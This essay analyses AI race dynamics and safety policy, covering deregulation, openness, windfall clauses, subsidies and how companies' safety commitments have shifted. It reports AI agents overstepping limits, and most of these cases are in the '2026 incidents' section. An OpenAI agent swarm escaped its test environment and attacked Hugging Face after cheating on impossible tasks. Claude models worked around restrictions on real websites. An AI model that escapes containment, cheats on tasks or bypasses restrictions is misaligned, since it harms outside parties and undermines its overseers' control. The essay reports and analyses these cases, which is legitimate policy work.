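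This promise answers the complaint that a company which stops alone lets others take the lead, because the company risks only the time it takes to find out whether anyone will follow. Irving concedes that such a promise is hard to carry out. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. A pause that can end at any time is also less convincing to rivals than the permanent stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's delay differs from such a pause because the company's other research continues and the length of the delay depends on its own progress, not on what rivals do.

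### The argument that the United States must lead

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the removal of rules that he saw as threats to American leadership in AI. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. AI companies made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the government that March, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

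The government was then preparing its AI Action Plan, which it published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The plan describes a contest for global dominance in which the winner sets the world's standards and gains economic and military advantages. It tells agencies to remove rules that hold AI back. It also supports research into how AI models work and government testing of the most capable ones for threats to national security, but it treats safety mostly as something to pursue without slowing down.

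The administration kept to this view when the companies changed their minds. ABC News reports that on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump accepted there could be some guardrails but said "negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen. He suggested that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", provided the US didn't lose its edge over China.

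The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, as Chitwood (2026) reports in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*. He added that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that this power is real and that the government can use it to get extra safeguards. But power that depends on one person's judgement gives a cautious company no assurance that its rivals will face the same treatment, so it does little to end a race. At the end of September, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with six companies. Vance stressed at the time that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

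Amodei partly agrees. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports export controls to hold China back. But he draws the opposite conclusion about rules. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his November essay, he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, the country can give up some of its lead to improve safety when the danger is greatest. A government that refuses every precaution because it might shrink the lead gets no safety benefit from being ahead. The lead may still bring worthwhile military and economic benefits, but those are a separate argument.

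Lifland, whose group also works on how to slow AI down, thinks the American lead is far too short, because he expects that making the risk very low will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown between the two countries. If China insisted on racing, he would restart development but go only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. According to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, China's government promotes cooperation and rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest others must stop it from winning.

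### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress has been slow to act, so states have written most of the binding American rules on AI. People who fear that regulation will make the country lose its lead have therefore concentrated on state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

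The administration then tried other routes. The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal funds. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so overriding state laws, which lawyers call "preemption", still requires Congress or a court victory.

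There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, because a developer sells the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of requirements could take a lot of effort without making anyone safer. That case supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but the 2025 moratorium offered no federal law in return, so it would have left frontier developers with no rules in place of the several state ones.

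Anthropic has taken more than one position on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium. The company's later policy framework said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict, according to The Decoder. After a draft of Anthropic's own bill leaked, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. By November, Amodei was asking mainly for a federal minimum. Critics can fairly ask which of these positions the company's lobbyists will support when a real bill comes up.

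### Could removing safeguards make a country less secure?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the national argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", which he defines as the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He takes security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would achieve it, instead of arguing that countries should cooperate. He thinks deregulation could do so only if a country's lead lasted, safety rules slowed innovation a lot, and being ahead without safeguards left the country more secure overall.

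He rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed may lose its advantage and still face the danger. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He cites research on environmental law, including a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

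On the third, Abiri argues that dropping safeguards creates dangers over three periods. In the near term, it helps adversaries use AI for cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Somewhat later, it spreads the ability to make biological weapons to groups that could never have made them before. In the long term, countries racing toward human-level AI may deploy systems that nobody can control. If every country deregulates because it expects the others to, all of them end up less secure.

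The first of these arguments is the easiest to question. Test scores don't measure a lead in time, because they can converge when the leading systems are close to a test's maximum, even while one country stays months ahead on harder work. A short lead could also matter more than it used to. If AI is speeding up its own development, a country that is three months ahead at the right moment might widen its lead instead of being caught. And if leads do vanish within months, a government could conclude that it must not slow down at all, which is the opposite of what Abiri wants.

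The environmental comparison works for some AI rules but not others. Safety tests, incident reports and liability might cost little and make customers more willing to buy, just as cleaner cars found buyers. But a waiting period or a limit on capability is meant to slow developers, so its supporters have to show that the delay is worth it.

Abiri's claim about biological weapons also has a gap. If capabilities spread quickly, a terrorist who can't get dangerous help from an American model may soon get it from a foreign one, and American safeguards would then only delay the harm. The delay could still be valuable because it gives governments time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But one country wouldn't necessarily be safer if it alone held back, even though everyone would be safer if no country raced. To be safer, it would need safeguards that protect it whatever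 its rivals do.

Some safeguards help a developer keep its lead, and protection against theft is the clearest case. A rival that steals a model's weights benefits from the leader's work without paying for it, and can remove the safety measures. A law that required every American frontier developer to guard its weights as closely as Anthropic now says it does would take staff and money away from capability research, but even a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have good reason to pass it.

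## Open publication and outside funding as ways to change incentives

Guarding model weights helps a developer keep its lead. People who favour open publication want developers to share what they learn instead, so that a lead is worth less and nobody gains much by hurrying. Others want governments or charities to pay for careful work that customers don't reward. Both approaches leave developers free to choose, but try to change what they earn by racing or taking care.

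### Safety findings, capability findings and weights

A developer that promises to be "open" might mean any of three things. It might publish safety findings, such as a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users. It might publish capability findings, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Or it might release a model's weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and alter the model but doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer made it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, a more useful question than whether openness is good in general.

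Open publication is easiest to justify for safety findings. Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing them seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. A team can measure gains in its model's capability fairly objectively, but it gets less feedback about safety and can more easily fool itself. Outsiders can correct its mistakes, and they may care more about safety than the developer's staff because they have less to gain from a stronger product. The proviso matters because some safety findings, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, also make the model easier to sell.

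Publishing a model's weights raises different problems. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people disagree about whether open models help or hinder oversight, how much they help malicious users, and whether they spread power more evenly across the industry. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary AI far greater than any catastrophe from the misuse of open systems. But a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. Choi and colleagues' more hopeful results about early release assume that firms can withdraw a faulty product, so those results don't apply to a model that anyone can download.

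### How openness makes a race closer

People disagree most about sharing capability findings, which Bostrom finds has opposing effects on a race. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety, and they should find it easier to cooperate. But if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will stay close to the front.

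A close race makes it hard for the leader to pause. Suppose a developer can only build and test a system's controls once the rest of the system works, and this takes six months. If several rivals are a few weeks behind, a team that spends those six months on controls loses its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A narrow lead also rules out precautions that make the system worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could use the slow version while it looks for something better, but a developer that is barely ahead would be overtaken.

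In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by enmity. Openness lowers both, so it raises safety only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the lead. For example, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.3. If publication cuts the lead to 0.1 and enmity to 0.5, safety falls to 0.2. With the same reduced lead but enmity of 0.25, safety rises to 0.4.

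Publication shrinks a developer's lead almost automatically, because rivals can use whatever they read. It reduces enmity only if the losers share in the rewards, and a company that can read its rival's papers but is losing customers to that rival receives only a small share.

Bostrom also expects a general push for openness to speed up capability research more than safety work, because safety researchers tend to publish anyway. That would narrow the safety margin, though he thinks the effect on speed is modest. He worries less about openness early on, because if dangerous systems are still far away, today's findings will have spread by the time they matter. A developer could therefore start open and become closed later. But if it can withdraw its promise of openness at the crucial moment, rivals have no assurance that it will share the benefits.

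### What complete openness would do

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan gets a much more favourable result by taking openness to its limit. Suppose every company publishes every capability finding at once. They all then work from one shared frontier, which advances according to their average research share

$$z = \frac{x_1+\dots+x_N}{N}.$$

No company can get ahead, so each has a $1/N$ chance of the prize whatever it does. Its expected payoff is

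$$U = e^{-H(z)}\,e^{-rT(z)}\left(B+\frac{\Pi}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the total danger, $T$ is the arrival date, $\Pi$ is the prize and $B$ is what the company has at stake apart from the prize. If $\tau$ is the number of months that a unit of extra research saves, then a company that does slightly more research changes the logarithm of its payoff at the rate

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[r\tau(z)-H'(z)\right].$$

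The factor $1/N$ scales the benefit and the danger equally, so it doesn't affect when the company stops. The company stops when $H'/\tau$, the danger that one more month would remove, equals $r$. This is the same threshold as under a common rule, so the companies slow down as much as they would under that rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. This is lower than the 12% from removing the contest alone, because each company now bears all the danger its own research adds.

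This arrangement requires someone to make the companies publish, but it doesn't require limits on speed. Gan doesn't claim that companies will be open without enforcement, and names three ways real releases fall short.

Companies may publish their findings late, which does the most harm when they are already hurrying. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the second half of the rise in capability takes only about three months. A company that publishes three months late could therefore complete the rise while its published findings covered only the first half. The same lag would matter less in a slower race.

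They may also keep some research private. Gan doesn't calculate how much secrecy the result can survive, but a small change to the model gives a rough answer. Let a fraction $\phi$ of the progress from each company's research stay with that company, while the rest advances everyone equally. The hurdle becomes

$$r+\phi(N-1)(r+\kappa\pi),$$

which rises in a straight line from the common rule's hurdle to the racing company's. The table combines this formula with Gan's figures for the danger at each hurdle.

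| Progress kept private | Hurdle for a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 6% |
| 6% | 0.75% | 12% |
| 31% | 2.75% | 33% |
| 53% | 4.5% | 49% |
| All | 8.3% | 75% |

Withholding 6% of findings doubles the risk compared with publishing everything. Publishing about half still cuts the risk by a third compared with publishing nothing, although companies would presumably withhold their most valuable findings.

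The third problem is that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic companies publish and share nothing in return. Gan leaves this out of the model but notes that sharing findings only among domestic companies would require a way to keep foreigners from getting them.

Bostrom's account fits today's industry better than Gan's does. Gan gives every company the same computing power, but real developers have very different amounts, and a developer with more chips can turn a shared finding into a stronger model sooner. Publication would therefore shift the competition to chips. Gan's companies also start level, so the model leaves out Bostrom's main worry, that openness could erase a careful leader's lead. That worry matters less if leads are short and nobody uses them for safety. Even so, the benefits in Gan's model depend on every company publishing nearly everything, and competing companies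 have strong reasons to withhold findings.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness

Soon after OpenAI was founded, Bostrom noted that openness was part of its identity. Elon Musk, a co-founder, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold all its power.

OpenAI moved away from open publication in stages. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" in 2023 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models but kept its most capable ones closed.

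OpenAI roughly followed the path Bostrom described, open at first and closed later, and its early promise did little to bind it. We can't tell from this case whether competition or safety did more to change the company's policy, since both were reasons for secrecy. The case also doesn't test Gan's result, because everyone publishes in Gan's model, while a company that publishes alone gives its findings to rivals and may get nothing in return. Bostrom points out that talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives employers a reason to allow it. At OpenAI, that pressure wasn't strong enough to get the details of GPT-4 published.

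### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, aims to lower enmity without shrinking the lead. O'Keefe and others proposed it in 2020 mainly to spread the wealth from AI. Bova and colleagues then asked how it would affect safety.

Suppose the winner donates a share $\tau$ of the prize, and $d$ measures how much the companies dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

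$$\text{winner: } 1-\tau d, \qquad \text{loser: } (1-\tau)(1-e)+\tau(1-d).$$

The winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by $(1-\tau)e$, and dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity. If enmity is 1, $d=0.4$ and half the prize is pledged, the winner gets 0.8 instead of 1 and the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing.

Even a company that knows it is ahead can gain from the clause. If its lead is 0.3, the clause raises its safety to 0.48, as in the earlier example, and its expected payoff from 0.3 to $0.8\times0.48$, or 0.38. The laggard's payoff rises from 0 to 0.14. But a leader that is 0.9 ahead would refuse, because its expected payoff is 0.9 without the clause and only 0.8 with it.

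That is a reason to sign early, before anyone knows who will lead. Companies may also expect an early promise to cost them little if they consider enormous profits unlikely. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to back out when they later learn their position in the race. Companies will also mind giving the money away less if they help choose the causes it funds. Bostrom suggests that developers could own shares in one another, which would have a similar effect because each would profit from a rival's success.

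### Paying for safe AI instead of banning dangerous AI

McGinnis, who opposes bans on AI research, wants the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that won't use its autonomy to endanger people. He thinks officials know too little to list requirements for it and can't define success clearly enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposes grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. McGinnis hopes that friendly AI with a head start in computing power could help prevent dangers from other kinds of AI.

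In Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he repeats the call for grants and adds that the United States should offer green cards to computer scientists who have doctorates and pass security checks. But his plan would fund capability research and safety work together, so it would widen the safety margin only if safety work advanced faster. The head start he hopes for would also now cost far more than a modest programme could pay.

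Grants have one clear advantage over bans because developers have no reason to hide from them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Seth Baum, distinguishes constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, from incentives, which encourage or discourage them. It says both come from outside the field and usually need some way to check that people comply. With a grant, the main thing to check is whether the money really pays for safety. A developer might relabel capability research to qualify, or accept the grant and cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

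Baum also favours measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as social norms and messages from people they respect. Funders can support this by paying for the training and early careers of safety researchers, who may later take those norms into companies.

### When a subsidy makes a race more dangerous

Paying for computing power is another option, and it can go wrong. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance than rivals raises a developer's chance of winning. Performance $p$ and safety $s$ depend on the computing power spent on each:

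$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $s$ is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so $s=9$ means nine to one. The number $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

If cheaper computing power leads a developer to multiply both kinds of spending by $c$, its safety changes by a factor of $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore lowers safety when $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 12% when $\theta$ is 1.5 and lowers it to about 8.5% when $\theta$ is 0.5. A government that doesn't know $\theta$ can't tell whether a general subsidy or a tax on chips would be better.

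Subsidizing one developer can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. If it is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the recipient can stop worrying about performance and devote much of its computing power to safety. The chance of disaster then falls toward zero. A small subsidy often raises the chance of disaster because it intensifies the race without deciding the winner. The result for large subsidies depends on the assumption that developers want only to win. A developer that also valued more powerful AI for its own sake would use some of the extra computing power to improve performance.

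Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the careful developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views differ just a little, subsidising the careful developer often reduces safety. If "careful" means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because this reduces the pressure on the one most tempted to cut corners, while the careful one doesn't cut many anyway. But a government that openly subsidised less careful developers would give developers a reason to look reckless.

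These findings come from solving the model at many chosen values, so they aren't general proofs. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work study contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would avoid some of these problems because it pays for safety directly.

### Safety conditions on grants for DNA research

Funders can set safety conditions, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to hold off voluntarily on some risky recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, the following February supported having guidelines, and NIH issued them on 23 June 1976.

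The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them too. The guidelines prohibited some experiments for the time being, including the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment. Because grants required compliance, the guidelines worked much like a ban on these experiments for anyone who depended on NIH money.

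Other federal agencies soon agreed, through a committee, to adopt the guidelines and to require the researchers they funded to follow them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies without federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, but many did.

Several things probably helped. Scientists had asked for the guidelines, so few saw them as an attack on their field. Baum's institute gives the example of laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs, which mostly work with very little enforcement because people accept them. The guidelines also still allowed a great deal of useful research, and NIH revised them as scientists learned more about the risks. Above all, a scientist who ignored the rules could lose the money that kept the laboratory open.

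Blue and Hogan (2024) warn against treating Asilomar as a model for AI. They criticise its reliance on experts to set the terms of regulation, and argue that the Future of Life Institute repeated Asilomar's faults with an invitation-only conference that produced a set of AI principles. This is a fair objection to letting AI researchers write the rules alone, but a weaker one to funders attaching conditions, since a government can consult the public before setting them.

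### Can grants still steer frontier developers?

Losing a grant would threaten a frontier developer now far less than it threatened a university laboratory in 1976. In February 2025, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for similar work. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Much of that served ordinary cloud customers and other products, and the two programmes are only part of the funding for safety. But even ten times their combined size would be less than 1% of Alphabet's spending.

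In Gan's model, a racing company that delays by one month gives up 2.75% of its stake. If all the companies had already slowed to the common pace, its share of the reduced danger would be worth only about 0.08% of its stake. A funder paying the company to wait would have to make up the difference. For a company with $500 billion at stake, that would be about $13 billion for the first month, far more than any existing safety grant.

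The US government is also weakening its own influence over researchers. Pedraza Fariña (2025) discusses a proposal by Peter Lee to expand the National Science Foundation's requirement that grant applicants show their project's broader impacts. The idea could extend to AI safety. But the Trump administration has made deep cuts to science funding, so the government has fewer researchers to set conditions for.

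Grants can still pay for safety methods that developers later adopt, and for outside researchers who test developers' claims. That makes safety methods available sooner, even if no developer slows down. To influence developers' choices, a funder would need to control something they can't easily get elsewhere, and computing power is the best candidate. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud providers already charge different customers different prices. A provider could give a discount to developers that meet a safety standard, although one that profits from a developer's growth may not want to enforce the standard strictly. A government that pays for data centres could set the same condition with less of a conflict of interest.

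## Evidence on whether competition has weakened safety work

Race models predict that close rivals neglect safety. The history of real companies can test this prediction, but a company can do poor safety work for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its engineers may misunderstand a new system, or its managers may rush to please investors or meet a deadline they set themselves.

Timing can help separate these causes. If a company plans a month of tests and cuts them to a week just after a rival announces a better model, the announcement probably contributed to the cut. A written policy is also good evidence if it names rivals as a reason to relax a safeguard. Employees can describe the pressure they felt, but they may not know why their managers made a decision. Managers know why, but they have a reason to blame competition, since that sounds better than saying the safety work was expensive.

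### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google's event. One OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but another representative admitted that it had compressed the safety review, according to a July 2024 article reposted on techyes.pages.dev. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems behave as people intend, left the same month. He complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The launch date suggests competition with Google in particular, but Leike's complaint was about commercial priorities in general.

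In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models and that the tests had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to assess GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

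Automation could explain part of the reduction, because it lets a company check more in less time, but it doesn't explain why the tests became less thorough. Both articles connect the cuts to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, but neither traces a specific cut to a rival's release. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety policy. A former employee told the newsletter that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed through. That confusion sounds more like poor organisation than a response to rivals.

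Companies have also released models before publishing documents that describe their risks, or without publishing a separate report at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report because it didn't consider it a frontier model. A late document doesn't prove that the company tested the model late, but until the document appears, outsiders can't tell whether testing is finished, and by then many people may already be using the model.

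Google's launch of Gemini 3 led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red" in December 2025 and tell staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Built In criticises OpenAI for racing to release new tools while customers are still learning to use the old ones. The code red delayed other products, such as advertising, but it isn't clear that it shortened any safety tests.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

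OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out which safeguards its models need at each level of danger. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This relaxation of the policy didn't depend on what rivals did.

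A reasonable argument for the clause about rivals is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by withholding a similar one. However, the clause lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. If every other company promised only to stay a little safer than the worst one, they could all keep their promises while safety got much worse. The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals to affect its safeguards, but not that they had already done so.

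Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

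Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). But it was acting on a prediction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a future in which careful developers pause and those with the weakest protections set the pace, and says this "has not yet arisen".

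Anthropic also had reasons for rewriting the policy that didn't depend on rivals. Anthropic (2026) says it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for it for about a year, partly because some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

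Another reason was that Anthropic doubted one company could ever meet the strictest security requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". This reason is only partly separate from competition, because a company with no rivals could wait until that protection existed.

An appendix to the new policy describes what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations. The last row of this table gives the main case the appendix leaves out.

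| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
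| Competitors are close and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Race models predict the most danger in that last situation, which is also where the company has kept the most freedom to continue. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change amounts to giving up on hard commitments, although he would rather the company abandon them openly than break them just before a release.

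According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the companies tied their pledges to what competitors do.

But Anthropic's original policy also helped raise standards. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 announcement, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Competitors therefore seem to have copied the safety promises and later the retreat from them.

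### The incidents of 2026

The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei escaped from its test environment in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could hack, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

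OpenAI's technical report describes a series of missed warnings. An internal team noticed some of the behaviour in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the company found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and shut it down. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents began reaching the internet again the next day. The company didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

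Resuming after two days looks hasty, but OpenAI doesn't cite competition as the reason. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so there was no launch date to meet. Competition may still have left the company with too few people watching its tests. The outside investigators couldn't determine whether it did, because their scope excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation.

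Other incidents point more clearly to error. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after an outside testing firm set up a test incorrectly. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute is a government body that sells no AI, so this kind of accident can happen without a commercial race.

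In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic took two months to detect and report one of these actions. These events don't directly show that competition was a cause, though a company that felt less hurried might have checked its records sooner.

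Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed mistakes inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of them, including directly training a model on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Again, competition may have made such mistakes more likely, but they don't show that it did.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

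OpenAI's response to the summer's events suggests that competition does not always override caution. The company paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". The monitoring alone takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

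OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its Preparedness Framework required a pause. In this case, a voluntary policy worked under competitive pressure. But OpenAI also began rewriting that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the same rule may not apply next time.

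Anthropic also paused some training (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI stopped again in September. By then, the companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Berkowitz reports that Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

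These decisions are evidence against the idea that no company can slow down unless its competitors do too. But most of them came after an accident or a serious warning about a model. Competition could still make a company less careful before an accident, when nobody outside is watching. Politics may also have influenced the decisions. A TechSpot article questions how much of OpenAI's slowdown was due to a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders. If the threat contributed, the prospect of regulation had some effect before Congress passed anything.

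In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public before any comparable public accident had occurred. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it identified thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and it probably gave up sales by doing so.

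Even so, Mythos is consistent with the race models, which predict that a company with a large lead has room to be careful. Anthropic also released a related model with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after first limiting it to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Only the April restriction is good evidence of voluntary caution, because the government asked for or ordered the later ones.

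After finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which makes them less realistic. Like the training pauses, the suspension came after things had gone wrong.

### More outside testing, with limits

Outside testing has grown while competition has intensified. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from the company's deployed models and was published with a review by METR. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Since August, developers have been able to give the US government up to 30 days to review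 certain models before release.

Safety research more broadly has also grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more safety benchmarks, more organisations with responsible AI policies and more countries with government safety institutes, but it also finds that this growth isn't keeping pace with the use of AI. A company can therefore do more safety work than before and still have a smaller safety margin.

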